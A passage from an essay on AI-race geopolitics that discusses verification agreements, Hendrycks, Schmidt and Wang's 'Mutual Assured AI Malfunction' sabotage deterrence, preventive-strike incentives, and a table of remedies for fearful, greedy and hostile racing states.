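Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that agreements that only verify compliance would become "unstable and dangerous" if a state might gamble on a decisive advantage. They judge an agreement by how little a state would gain by breaking it first. By that standard, chips that enforce a limit automatically are better than cameras that record violations.

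### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of agreements. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that a state trying to dominate its rivals through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from hacking that quietly ruins a training run to missile strikes on a data center. They think the AI powers are already in this position.

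Such a threat depends on visibility at least as much as a treaty does. A government can't deter a project it doesn't know about, and if it can't tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, it may attack the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want transparency into data centers. They also recommend telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and building data centers far from cities.

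The plan requires each country to leave its laboratories open to attack. McNamara was glad when the Soviets protected their missiles, but under this plan a better protected laboratory would be a danger, because nobody could stop the work inside it.

The temptation to attack early is the main danger. Suppose a state expects to lose 500 units of value if a rival's project succeeds, and 50 to retaliation if it sabotages the project. It should attack once it thinks the project is more than 10 percent likely to succeed. If it expects to lose 5,000 from the rival's success, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and a worst-case planner would need hardly any evidence to attack.

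Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the temptation to attack preventively. They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Katzke and Futerman add that having non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, because the attacker could expect a milder response. The planned ladder of responses is meant to reduce this risk, but both sides would have to interpret it the same way during a crisis.

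Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that technological advances could make deterrence temporary. If developers need fewer chips for each new model, saboteurs will have the same trouble finding the chips that inspectors will.

### Fear, greed and hostility

The same remedy can work on one kind of racer and fail on another.

| Remedy | A frightened racer | A greedy racer | A hostile rival |
|---|---|---|---|
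| Publishing how capable each side's models are | Calms it if the gap is wide, alarms it if the gap is narrow | Shows it how hard it has to work to win | Shows it what to steal |
| Proof that the others have stopped | Lets it stop too | Makes the prize easier to take | Gives it a chance to pull ahead |
| Inspections with penalties | Work if the inspectors catch enough | Work if the likely penalty is larger than the gain | Give warning, which helps only if others can respond in time |
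| Outside auditors inside companies | Reassure it about careless competitors | Make cutting corners riskier, if the auditors can report it | Do nothing abroad |
| Threats of sabotage | May drive it to hide its work or strike first | May make racing too expensive | Deter it if it believes them |

Inspections with penalties are the only remedy here that gives all three some reason to hold back. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player gained 2 by racing against a rival that held back. With a penalty of 10, inspectors would need to catch only a little more than 20 percent of cheaters to outweigh that gain. That is much easier than reassuring a frightened government, which needs them to catch 80 or 98 percent.

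The US government could set such a penalty for American companies. The penalties available to the United States and China against each other are export controls, sabotage and a return to racing, and each would also hurt the country that imposed it.
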